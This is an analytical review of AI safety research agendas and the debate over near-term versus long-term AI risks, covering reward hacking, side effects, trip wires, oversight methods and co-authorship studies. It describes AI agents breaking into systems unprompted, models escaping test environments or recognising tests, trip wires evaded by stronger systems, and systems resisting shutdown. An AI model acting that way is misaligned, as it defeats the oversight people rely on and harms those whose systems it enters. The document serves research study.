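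Narayanan and Kapoor's account of public attention partly undermines the simple distraction argument. The break-ins by swarms of AI agents in the summer of 2026 attracted only a few headlines when they became known. The later resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, received far more coverage. Narayanan and Kapoor blame a "warped media environment" that favours existential risk over better-grounded concerns. But they also say the break-ins received little notice because hacks are in the news every day, these did no known harm to ordinary people, and only about half a percent of Americans in Gallup polls name AI or computer technology as the most important issue. Existential risk clearly attracts more attention than hacking, but Coxon's warning cannot have caused the initial neglect of the break-ins because it came afterwards, when there was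 little attention to divert from them.

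## Whether the same research serves both horizons

The distraction argument depends on the assumption that work on present harms and work on long-term risks compete for the same researchers and money. They compete less if the same research can serve both. Conn noticed signs of this at four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. Researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues, but the work they described concerned control, transparency and bias, which would also matter for much more advanced systems.

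### Baum's alternative to presentists and futurists

Baum thought the camps he called presentists and futurists were having the wrong argument, which he traced to their different starting points. Many futurists begin with the ethical principle that future lives count as much as present ones. They then look for whatever could affect the most lives, and turn to AI only because it might. Presentists mostly begin with AI itself, prefer problems they can test, and then ask how existing systems affect society. Baum found it ironic that a belief in equality leads some people to oppose racial bias in sentencing software and others to neglect it in favour of dangers that could affect far more people.

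He proposed a different division, between "societalists", who want people to develop AI for the benefit of society, and "intellectualists", who want them to develop it for its own sake. Someone who pursues general AI out of curiosity is a futurist and an intellectualist. Someone who wants fairer sentencing software is a presentist and a societalist, and could work with futurists who also care about AI's effects on society.

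Together they could bring about the change in research norms that Baum had proposed in his reply to Crawford. Baum expected such norms to last. If researchers get used to considering the social effects of ordinary AI, they will probably still do so when the AI now considered long-term has become ordinary. Expertise can last too. Legal scholars who learn how AI works to write rules for self-driving cars will be better prepared for later AI.

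This makes cooperation easier, but it does not settle how to divide a budget. OpenAI's stated mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is societalist, but it does not determine whether to spend the next million dollars on research into biased software or into systems that resist shutdown. Baum accepted that societalists would keep disagreeing about priorities and regarded this as normal politics. He also assumed that researchers who try to benefit society usually succeed. Stephen Casper's case against alignment research gives reason to doubt that assumption.

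### Agreement without shared reasons

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) calls the divide a mistake. According to its abstract, people who care about the long term should follow short-term issues because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect later outcomes. People who work on short-term issues could in turn use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

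The University of Cambridge article on moving beyond the two terms describes how algorithmic bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in far greater global inequality than exists today. If so, someone worried about the distant future has a reason to study biased software. But short-term and long-term researchers may still need different studies, because an audit of a lender's error rate would not measure the effect on later generations.

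Policy offers more room for agreement, because people can support the same measure for different reasons. *Bridging the gap* recommends using this kind of agreement, known in law as an "incompletely theorized agreement". Suppose a legislature considers a bill requiring companies to report AI incidents. One member wants to know about wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, another about agents that escape from test environments, and both vote for it.

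They may still disagree over the details. If the bill covered only incidents on the scale of Illinois's "catastrophic risk", nobody would have to report a wrongful arrest.

### The five problems of a cleaning robot

The strongest case for shared research comes from a technical paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues set superintelligence aside and examined accidents in ordinary machine learning. They defined an accident as a case where designers had a task in mind but the system they built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They thought extreme scenarios were unnecessary for discussing such accidents and often led to imprecise speculation.

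They sorted accidents into five problems, according to what goes wrong, and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things that matter | Knock over a vase because this is quicker than going round it |
| Reward hacking | The robot can satisfy the objective by cheating | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess |
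| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective costs too much to do often | Throw away a phone because it cannot ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | The robot causes harm while learning | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Use office cleaning methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced the paper, described these problems as "long-term research questions" and "minor issues today". Baum reported that Amodei thought they mattered for both near-term and long-term AI, and that the distinction was therefore unnecessary.

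Amodei's interest began with faults in existing products. In the interview published by Conn, he described speech recognition systems that did very well with unaccented American speakers and terribly with other accents, and Google photo software that had labelled people of colour as gorillas. An ethics researcher would call the second case racial bias, while a safety researcher might describe it as a system failing unpredictably in conditions its training hadn't covered. Both would want to know which people were missing from the training data.

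### A vase and a power grid

The same problem of side effects can arise at very different scales. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 0.1 points for every second it takes. The direct route takes 8 seconds but breaks a vase, and the route around the vase takes 10 seconds. The robot scores 9.2 if it breaks the vase and 9 if it doesn't. Since the designers gave the vase no value, a 0.2-point advantage is enough to make the robot break it.

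Suppose a very capable system manages a country's electricity and earns points for supplying it cheaply. It could cut costs by 0.2% by draining a reservoir through a hydroelectric dam, which would leave a town without drinking water. If the objective does not include drinking water, the system drains the reservoir. As with Dietterich and Horvitz's car that drives dangerously fast to the airport, the instruction left out something everyone takes for granted.

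The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases or draining reservoirs, but they could never list every kind of damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising change in general. The simplest version penalises any difference between the current state of the world and its state when the system started. The robot can then reduce its penalty by undoing changes that people make, for example by putting back a chair that someone has moved. The electricity system could likewise reduce its penalty by keeping a new hospital off the grid.

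A better version compares the world with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. But a robot that does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it, and a system running an electricity grid causes a blackout if it does nothing. The grid system would then be penalised for supplying power, because that is a large change compared with a blackout. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing a system's plans with a cautious policy known to be safe, which for the grid might be last year's operating schedule. The problem, the flawed remedies and the better one are the same at both scales.

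Another idea from Amodei and colleagues, limiting a system's "empowerment", does not serve both horizons. Empowerment measures how precisely a system can control what happens next. An agent locked in a small room has more of it if it has a key. But Amodei and colleagues note that a button that can cut the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because it can only be pressed or not pressed. The switch on a desk lamp counts as the same amount. In an office, where no single switch can do much harm, researchers might never notice this flaw. On the power grid, the measure would not reflect the danger of the most harmful thing the system could do.

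### Accidents at Uber, Tesla and a cancer hospital

The cleaning robot is imaginary, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases. It found that the technical descriptions captured part of what happened but missed much of the cause.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but, according to US accident investigators, rarely did. Raji and Dobbe stress the investigators' finding that the company had an "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the automated system but had come to rely on it too much and did not react in time.

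Their medical case concerns scalable oversight. A Texas cancer hospital spent $62 million over five years on a system based on IBM's Watson to recommend treatments. Privacy laws kept the system from using patients' records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help doctors. When a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer, the system could not quickly change its recommendations because the early evidence included only four lung cancer patients.

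Uber and Tesla already had safety mechanisms, but people did not use them as intended. Research on why organisations ignore warnings could help at both horizons, because a company that fails to monitor its test drivers may also fail to monitor its AI agents. The automatic pause in OpenAI's 2026 training guidelines addresses a similar weakness, since it does not depend on a person paying attention.

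### Problems that only look alike

A method that works on weak systems may fail on strong ones, even if the problem looks the same. Ben Goertzel, a researcher in general AI, has argued that creating systems with broad, human-like intelligence is "qualitatively different" from creating narrow ones. Baum cites this "core hypothesis" to explain why some people study only advanced AI. If Goertzel is right, what makes a narrow system safe may be irrelevant to a general one.

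Amodei and colleagues pointed out several cases where their own suggestions could stop working, one of which concerns Goodhart's law. A robot that cleans more rooms normally uses more bleach, but if designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. This mistake would never show up in a robot that could only clean or stand still, because it could use bleach only by cleaning.

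They also suggested having one AI system check another's behaviour for attempts to cheat. For this to work, the checker has to be more powerful, in some sense, than the system it checks. A developer can arrange that for a small model by using a bigger one, but not for the most capable model in existence.

The most serious difference may be what happens after a failure. Amodei and colleagues noted that developers of simple systems can often correct faults as they arise without too much harm. Suppose a safety method fails in 5% of deployments. If each failure breaks a vase, twenty deployments will break one vase on average, and the developer learns how to improve the method. If each failure is irreversible and catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophe in twenty deployments is 64%, and people may never get to use what they learn from it.

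This objection applies to particular methods, not to all research on weak systems. Amodei and colleagues also suggested training a model to predict the scores people would give, an idea close to the human feedback method behind ChatGPT. The approach carried over to a far more capable system because people could still tell good answers from bad ones.

### A test for when a result carries over

These examples suggest testing a method by working out why it succeeds on a weak system, then asking whether that reason would still hold if the system were much better at getting around the method. The table applies this test to some of the methods discussed so far and to the "trip wire", a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved system would leave alone. If a system exploits it, an alarm goes off and people can stop the system.

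| Method | Why it works on a weak system | Whether this holds for a strong one |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that a program never reads outside its own memory | The proof covers every possible input | Yes, if the proof's assumptions about the hardware are true |
| Penalising a list of harmful side effects | Designers can foresee most of what the system might do | No, because a stronger system has more options |
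| Capping the total reward | Extreme plans earn nothing extra | Partly; a robot could still earn the maximum by closing its eyes |
| Setting a trip wire | The system does not recognise it | Only until the system recognises it |
| Asking people to choose the better of two outputs | People can tell which is better | Only for work that people can still judge |
| Requiring companies to report incidents | People notice the failure and have time to respond | Not for failures that are hidden or irreversible |

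By this test, a result from today's systems, such as the memory proof, can be very useful for the long term without anyone needing to predict what advanced AI will look like. By the same test, success in a product is weak evidence by itself. A penalty for listed side effects might work perfectly in a million offices only because an office robot has few options.

Researchers can check some of these answers by experiment. They can try the same method on a series of increasingly capable models. If an oversight method misses 2% of faults in the weakest model, 4% in the next and 8% in the one after that, it is a poor candidate for overseeing a much stronger model, even if 8% is tolerable in a current product. Researchers can also have a weak model supervise a stronger one on questions whose answers experts know, to imitate a future in which people are less capable than the systems they supervise.

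Such experiments can miss a sudden change. Suppose a trip wire catches 50 of 1,000 weak systems, then 30 of 1,000 stronger ones and none of the strongest. The strongest systems may be better behaved, or they may have learned to recognise the trip wire, and there would be no alarms in either case. Knowing why a method works is therefore more informative than knowing its past results, although researchers can be wrong about the reason too.

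### Who works with whom

If much of the research serves both horizons, one might expect people who study present harms to work with those who study advanced AI. The two largest studies of the literature compare AI ethics with AI safety, so they address only indirectly whether the two groups work together.

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that came from the safety list. A score of 1 means pure safety, 0 means pure ethics and anything in between is mixed. They scored each author in the same way, using all of the author's papers.

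They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together. The widely quoted figure of 83.1% is the share of these links that join two people from the same group. With two groups of equal size and co-authors chosen at random, the share would be about 50%, so 83.1% indicates a strong preference for one's own field.

However, 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network with at least two papers are mixed. It is hard to see how more than four-fifths of all collaborations could take place within pure safety or pure ethics if most of the authors belong to neither.

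The apparent explanation, based on the other published figures, is that Roytburg and Miller either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. If there are only two groups, then for every 100 links between the fields there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. Links within a field are therefore 491 of 591, or 83.1%, which matches the published total.

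Leaving out authors who work in both fields makes the fields look more separate than they are, because these authors are the most likely to connect them. Assigning each of these authors to one field has the same effect, because a safety specialist's collaboration with one of them may then be counted as work within safety.

The 51% figure, however, overstates how many people work in both fields. An author with nineteen papers on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and one that mentions copyright counts as mixed. The keywords are also imprecise. When Roytburg and Miller tested them on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the false positive rate was 41.3% for the safety list and 56% for the ethics list. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined whether the rest counted as safety or ethics.

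*Mind the Gap!* also claims that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but its detailed results are for authors rather than papers. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The 5% of authors with the most connections, about 230 people, appear on 88.1% of these chains.

When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, the top 5% still appeared on 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors. It has little to do with the divide between the fields, so it is weak evidence that the link between them is unusually fragile.

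Their measure of distance between researchers also shows a moderate gap. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. Pairs of safety researchers are better connected than these mixed pairs, at 23.6%, but pairs of ethics researchers are slightly worse connected, at 15.0%. With chains of up to seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and pairs from the same field is no longer statistically significant.

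### Where the two literatures meet

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what papers discuss rather than who wrote them. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna score each paper from 1 to 4 on "engagement", which is how seriously it discusses the other field's views, and on "integration", which is how far it combines ideas from both fields. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. They left out 19 of their 3,555 papers because they could not obtain the full text.

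| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

A paper in the "coexistence" group mentions the other field's concerns alongside its own but hardly discusses them. A "confrontation" paper rejects the other field's view of the problem, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control are based on abilities that real systems often lack. A "bridging" paper discusses the other field's views and tries to build on the views of both fields.

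Despite the 95.4% figure, about 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers do mention the other field, but a passing citation earns an engagement score of only 2. More importantly, the scores do not measure whether research is useful to both sides. A paper on recognising unfamiliar accents could help current users of speech recognition software and also improve methods for handling distributional shift, but it would count as disengaged if it mentioned neither debate.

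The fields engage with each other most often over value alignment. Moral reasoning is a topic in 18 of the 59 bridging papers and 10 of the 32 confrontation papers, or about 31% of each, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Training a model to predict people's preferences appears in 15 of the bridging papers (about 25%) and 12 of the confrontation papers (about 38%), compared with about 10% of disengaged papers.

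This is probably because value learning raises both a technical and an ethical question. Safety researchers can train a model to follow a set of preferences, but someone has to decide whose preferences to use. Bridging papers apply a safety method to that decision. Confrontation papers often dispute that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target for a system.

By contrast, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no bridging or confrontation papers on technical robustness and resistance to attack, although 20% of disengaged papers cover it. At that rate, about 12 of the 59 bridging papers would have covered it. An engineer can measure how often a model misclassifies altered images without asking whose values it should follow, so the need for help from ethics is less obvious.

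Yet robustness also involves choices about who benefits. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models biased against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that making a learning system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Improving one kind of safety can therefore make another worse, and researchers who follow only one field may not notice.

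### How far to trust the model's classifications

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured their agreement with GPT-6 Luna by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, and rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh revised some of their own scores. The later figures don't measure agreement between independent judgments, because the model's reasons prompted the revisions.

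The check also covered few of the papers in the largest group. It included all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three small groups, but only 100 of those it had classed as disengaged. Even if the model had been right about all 100, its error rate for the rest could plausibly be as high as 3%, or about 100 of 3,373 papers, compared with 163 in the three small groups together. The results show that serious discussion between the fields is rare, but the count of 59 papers that build bridges may not be exact.

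The figures on value alignment and robustness were produced differently. One of the two researchers assigned topics to all the papers from their titles and abstracts, and no one independently checked the assignments. The gap between 0 and 20% for robustness is large enough that a few mistakes would hardly matter, but smaller differences between topics are less reliable.

### Why ethics and safety are a rough proxy for time

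Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the division between ethics and safety as "often a proxy" for the tension between present harms and long-term risks. Their method could not show how good a proxy it is, because they sorted papers by where they appeared or who produced them. They counted every paper from two conferences as ethics, including recent ones on jailbreaking and poisoned training data, which are also safety topics. The safety papers come mainly from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and they include work on both today's chatbots and machines that redesign themselves.

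Roytburg and Miller's keywords have a similar problem. Their safety list includes prompt injection, which already threatens people who use AI agents, and their ethics list includes meaningful human control, which may matter more as AI becomes more capable. They also gave their language model an example of a safety paper, about making language models less likely to produce harmful content, which can help users immediately.

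As a result, some collaborations across the two horizons do not appear in these studies. If an expert on prompt injection writes a paper with someone who studies self-improving systems, Roytburg and Miller would count it as a collaboration within safety. Their network also misses methods that spread without a shared author, because they used co-authorship rather than citations, which they considered too noisy. If researchers use a method from a paper on cleaning robots to train a language model, the network shows no link unless they also write a paper with the robot researchers.

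## Agendas organised by something other than time

Since 2015, several groups have written research agendas that sort much the same topics by technical problem, stage of work or type of risk. The choice of categories can affect what researchers study, because a topic with its own heading is easier to notice and fund than one mentioned only in passing.

### The White House report of 2016

In 2016 the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report's chapters cover policy areas such as regulation, the workforce and fairness, but the council still divided concerns into short-term and long-term to decide which should drive policy.

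The council's report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not those concerns are justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and to invest in research on more capable systems and how to manage them. The council expected general AI to be at least decades away, and the two officials who introduced the report said it was very unlikely within 20 years.

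This reasoning works when the same policy is best whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. Better security for government computers is worthwhile either way, so officials can pay for it without agreeing about superintelligence. But suppose inspecting advanced models for signs that they could evade control costs $100 million, and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the fears are justified and none otherwise. Officials then need a view on how likely the fears are to be right, because the inspections are worth their cost only if that chance is more than 1%. In 2016 there were no such models to inspect, and the council's claim was reasonable. By 2026 Illinois had legislated on models that evade their developer's control, and the value of that policy depends heavily on whether the fears are justified.

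The council rejected long-term concerns as a guide to policy, but it supported research. Russell and colleagues had asked for research on very capable AI rather than laws about it, so the council accepted much of what the long-term half of the 2015 agenda requested.

President Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired*. The World Economic Forum (2016) quoted his remark that most people worried less about the singularity than about whether a machine would replace them at work. According to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but he also saw some prudence in benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. Such benchmarks let a government postpone long-term policies without forgetting them, as long as officials decide beforehand which result would change their minds.

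The council also gave fairness a place it lacked in the 2015 agenda, putting it in the same chapter as safety. It reasoned that in both cases engineers need to avoid unintended behaviour and produce evidence that failures are unlikely.

### Four technical problems

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, named the 2015 agenda as an early attempt to identify safety problems in machine learning (ML), but they did not divide their own topics by time. They chose four technical problems, which a face recognition system that unlocks an office door can illustrate:

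- Robustness is the ability to cope with unusual conditions and deliberate attacks, such as an intruder in disguise.
- Monitoring includes the search for hidden faults, such as a trigger that opens the door to anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery.
- Alignment concerns the system's objective. If designers reward it for a low number of complaints, it may let everybody in.
- Systemic safety concerns the surroundings, including whether an attacker can take over the computer that works the lock.

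*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that the agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues takes a wider view of safety than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", because it includes monitoring and systemic effects. The agenda is narrower than the 2015 one in another respect, because Hendrycks and colleagues supported research on policy, privacy, fairness and ethics but left it to others.

They do consider time in their appendix, where they marked which risks each of 12 more specific problems would directly reduce. They ticked "future risks" for all 12, and at least one near-term risk for each. They based the ticks on their own judgement, not on an experiment. If they are right, the distinction between near-term and future risks can't help anyone choose between the problems, because work on any of them would reduce both.

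Hendrycks and colleagues instead rated each problem by its importance, how much other researchers neglected it, and how easily they could make progress. Resistance to adversarial attacks, already a popular subject, scored lowest for neglect, and the use of machine learning to defend computers scored highest. They called the severity of automated cyberattacks "speculative", but the neglect of the subject gave them a reason to recommend it without settling how soon such attacks would come. Five years later, OpenAI's models took over AISI's hardened test network.

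Their argument for starting early does not depend on a forecast of superintelligence either. They cited a 1984 report on military aircraft, which found that engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to safety early in development. The internet's designers gave little thought to security, and decades of patches have not fully made up for it. People also need time to find the faults in safety methods. In the 19th century a mathematician published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody noticed the mistake for years.

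This is a better answer to Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars than a forecast, since it explains what people lose by waiting. However, the aircraft figure may not apply well to AI. Developers can replace a language model within months, so a bad decision about one model need not last as long as a flaw in an aircraft. But some early decisions have lasted, above all the reliance on trained networks whose workings nobody fully understands.

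### Stages of work in the Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on research priorities. Russell and Tegmark were on the eight-member committee that drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which divides technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. The order is still chronological, but it follows the stages of a system's life rather than the calendar, and it applies to a 2025 chatbot as well as to a future superintelligence.

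Verification, validity and control remain from the 2015 agenda, with much the same meanings. Security no longer has its own heading, and its topics now appear mainly under development, as resistance to attack, and under control, as containment. Law and ethics became a problem for designers, who have to specify that a system should obey the law and decide how it should treat people who disagree. The consensus does not cover questions such as who pays after a crash, because the committee excluded policy research.

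The committee argued for cooperation on "areas of mutual interest". Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, and the committee thought AI developers likewise had little to lose by sharing some kinds of research. This is a good reason for rivals to work together, but a poor way to rank topics, because research may be urgent even if it is too sensitive to share. That may be true of research on methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model, which the committee itself noted could be too sensitive.

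The revision that followed a second meeting, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), made societal resilience a fourth area because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. Stephen Casper, one of the three lead writers, had argued elsewhere for better preparation for disasters.

The revision also sorts the research by policy area, which shows obstacles that sorting by stage of work does not. In child safety, Bengio and colleagues considered the science fairly mature and wanted common standards, wider adoption, and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. Research on loss of control still lacks basic methods, including reliable tests for a model that can tell when someone is testing it. A funder who looked only at the stages of work might pay for more research in both areas, although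 child safety mainly needs companies to use existing methods.

### Misuse, malfunction and systemic risk

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence for policymakers. It identified gaps for researchers to fill but did not set out a research agenda. The report divided risks by source. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks result from widespread use and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

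Under this scheme, a chatbot that invents a court case and a system that nobody can switch off both count as malfunctions, whereas Russell and colleagues would have put them in different halves of their agenda. The grouping makes sense if loss of control results from ordinary unreliability, but it could mislead if the greater danger is a system that reliably pursues the wrong goal.

The scheme also separates some similar harms. It classes an AI agent's break-in at a company as malicious use if a criminal directed it, and as a malfunction if the agent broke in without being told to, as happened in 2026. The company needs many of the same defences in both cases.

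The argument for these priorities rests on an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. In the February report, Bengio and colleagues therefore concentrated on "emerging risks" from the most capable models, where they thought careful assessment would help most. The "emerging" risks include some that already cause documented harm. The narrower scope excludes bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered.

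### Where each subject went

| Scheme | Division | Economic effects | Law and ethics | Security | Long-term robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Time, defined by capability | Short-term | Short-term | Both halves | Long-term |
| National Science and Technology Council | Policy area, with time deciding priority | Own chapter | Chapters on regulation and on fairness | Chapter on global issues | A subject for research, with little effect on policy |
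| Hendrycks and colleagues | Technical problem | Asides under alignment | Mostly left to others | Robustness, monitoring and systemic safety | All four problems |
| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | Stage of work | Field tests and societal resilience | Specification of a system's behaviour | Development and control | Mainly control |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Type of risk | Systemic risks | No risk category | Mainly malicious use | Mainly malfunctions |

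Every scheme includes long-term robustness. Law and ethics are the least well represented, especially the questions about liability and privacy that made up much of the 2015 list. The placement of economic effects varies the most from scheme to scheme.

### A company that recruits fewer beginners

A hypothetical example illustrates what difference the headings make. A software company has an AI agent that does much of the work the company used to give to beginners, and this year it recruits 20 junior programmers instead of 50.

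The 30 missing jobs fall under the first question in the 2015 agenda, about which jobs machines will take over and when. Russell and colleagues also asked about remedies, such as apprenticeships and a stronger social safety net. Their division into short-term and long-term research fails only if the agent later becomes able to do all the company's work, because the long-term half of the agenda contains no economics.

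The National Science and Technology Council treated automation as AI's main economic effect "in the short term". It expected low-paid workers to suffer most, and wanted to retrain people for jobs in which AI would make them more productive. Programming could easily have been one of those jobs, so this approach draws attention to low-paid workers and away from the graduates the company turned down.

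Hendrycks and colleagues hardly treat the missing jobs as a safety problem. An agent meets their standard if it writes good code, resists attacks and does what the company wants. They discussed automation only under alignment, as part of the question of what values to give a machine. They warned that under extreme automation real GDP per person might become a worse guide to what people value, a worry also raised in 2015. They also listed how to treat automation's economic effects fairly among the ethical questions that future AI might help people answer.

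The Singapore committee would have researchers measure the loss of entry-level jobs. It listed labour among the subjects for field tests, along with deepfakes, privacy and education, and it wanted research on making the economy more resilient. It left out policy research, which would include studies of taxes or minimum wages. Under the heading "AI agents in the economy", the 2026 revision lists research on making agents reliable and secure enough for companies to adopt. If that research succeeds, the software company may hire even fewer beginners.

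The case fits the category of systemic risk well because nobody has misused the agent and nothing has malfunctioned. One company's decision has little effect on the economy, but if 10,000 companies did the same, 300,000 entry-level jobs would disappear. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported no effect on overall employment so far, but they found some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Their report indicates how large the problem might be but makes no policy recommendations.

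The oldest of the five schemes is still the most useful for AI's present effects on jobs, because Russell and colleagues asked about both the harm and the response. The later technical schemes are more precise about AI systems partly because they leave out the people who work alongside them.

### Why time lost ground

These groups justified their new schemes largely with ideas from safety engineering. The Singapore committee adopted "defence in depth", in which one layer of protection may stop what another misses. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compared layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up, and adapted their categories of risk from the US Defense Department. Planning in layers requires a list of different kinds of protection, which a division into two time horizons does not provide.

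Faster progress is another likely cause. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council saw "a broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, which made it easy to keep the two subjects apart. Language models are neither narrow nor general in the council's sense. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues described models that undermine human control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning of worse to come, so the topic belongs to both the short term and the long term. However, Amodei and colleagues had stopped using time as a heading by 2016, and Hendrycks and colleagues by 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The rapid progress since then therefore did not start the change, though it may have made other schemes more popular.

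A third explanation is that new institutions have responsibility for current models, and there is good evidence for this in the case of one document. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park asked for an assessment of advanced AI, and their declaration singled out risks at the "frontier". Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the February report to avoid duplicating other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel. These mandates explain why the report dropped bias and privacy, but not why it groups the remaining risks by source. They also do not apply to the 2021 agenda, which four researchers at a university and two companies wrote on their own initiative.

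A wish to avoid the old quarrel may explain why some agendas are not organised by time, but this is conjecture. Carina Prunkl, who had criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term" in 2020, was a lead writer of the February report. Russell and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about superintelligence, were both senior advisers. People with such different views may find it easier to work together if nobody has to say when superintelligence will arrive. But Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also wanted common ground in 2015, and they found it by dividing the subject by time, so a desire for agreement can lead to either kind of scheme.

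### Where time horizons survive

Some documents from 2025 and 2026 still use time or capability for particular purposes. The February report has a section on what AI might be able to do by 2030, with four scenarios that range from stagnation to faster progress. The section is there because of the evidence dilemma, since policymakers who need years to prepare have to consider systems that do not exist yet. The 2025 economics agenda on transformative AI sets a threshold for productivity growth, because many of its questions arise only if AI changes the economy that much.

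*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps a version of the old boundary between short-term and long-term work within its research on control. It separates conventional methods from those for very capable systems that might actively resist their supervisors. Both groups include off-switches. Switching off an ordinary system is difficult because every copy must be stopped and urgent tasks, such as driving a car, must be handed over to something safe. If the system resists, researchers also have to remove its reason for resisting. The distinction is useful here because the two cases require different research, regardless of timing.

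A slightly older agenda, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), uses time as a deadline. It sets a goal for safety and security to be met "by 2050", and lists work on all four of the problems from 2021 among the main ways to reach it. A common deadline keeps the economic and technical problems on one list, but it gives no guidance on which to solve first. If very capable AI arrived in 2035, a safety method finished in 2049 would meet the deadline but still be 14 years late.
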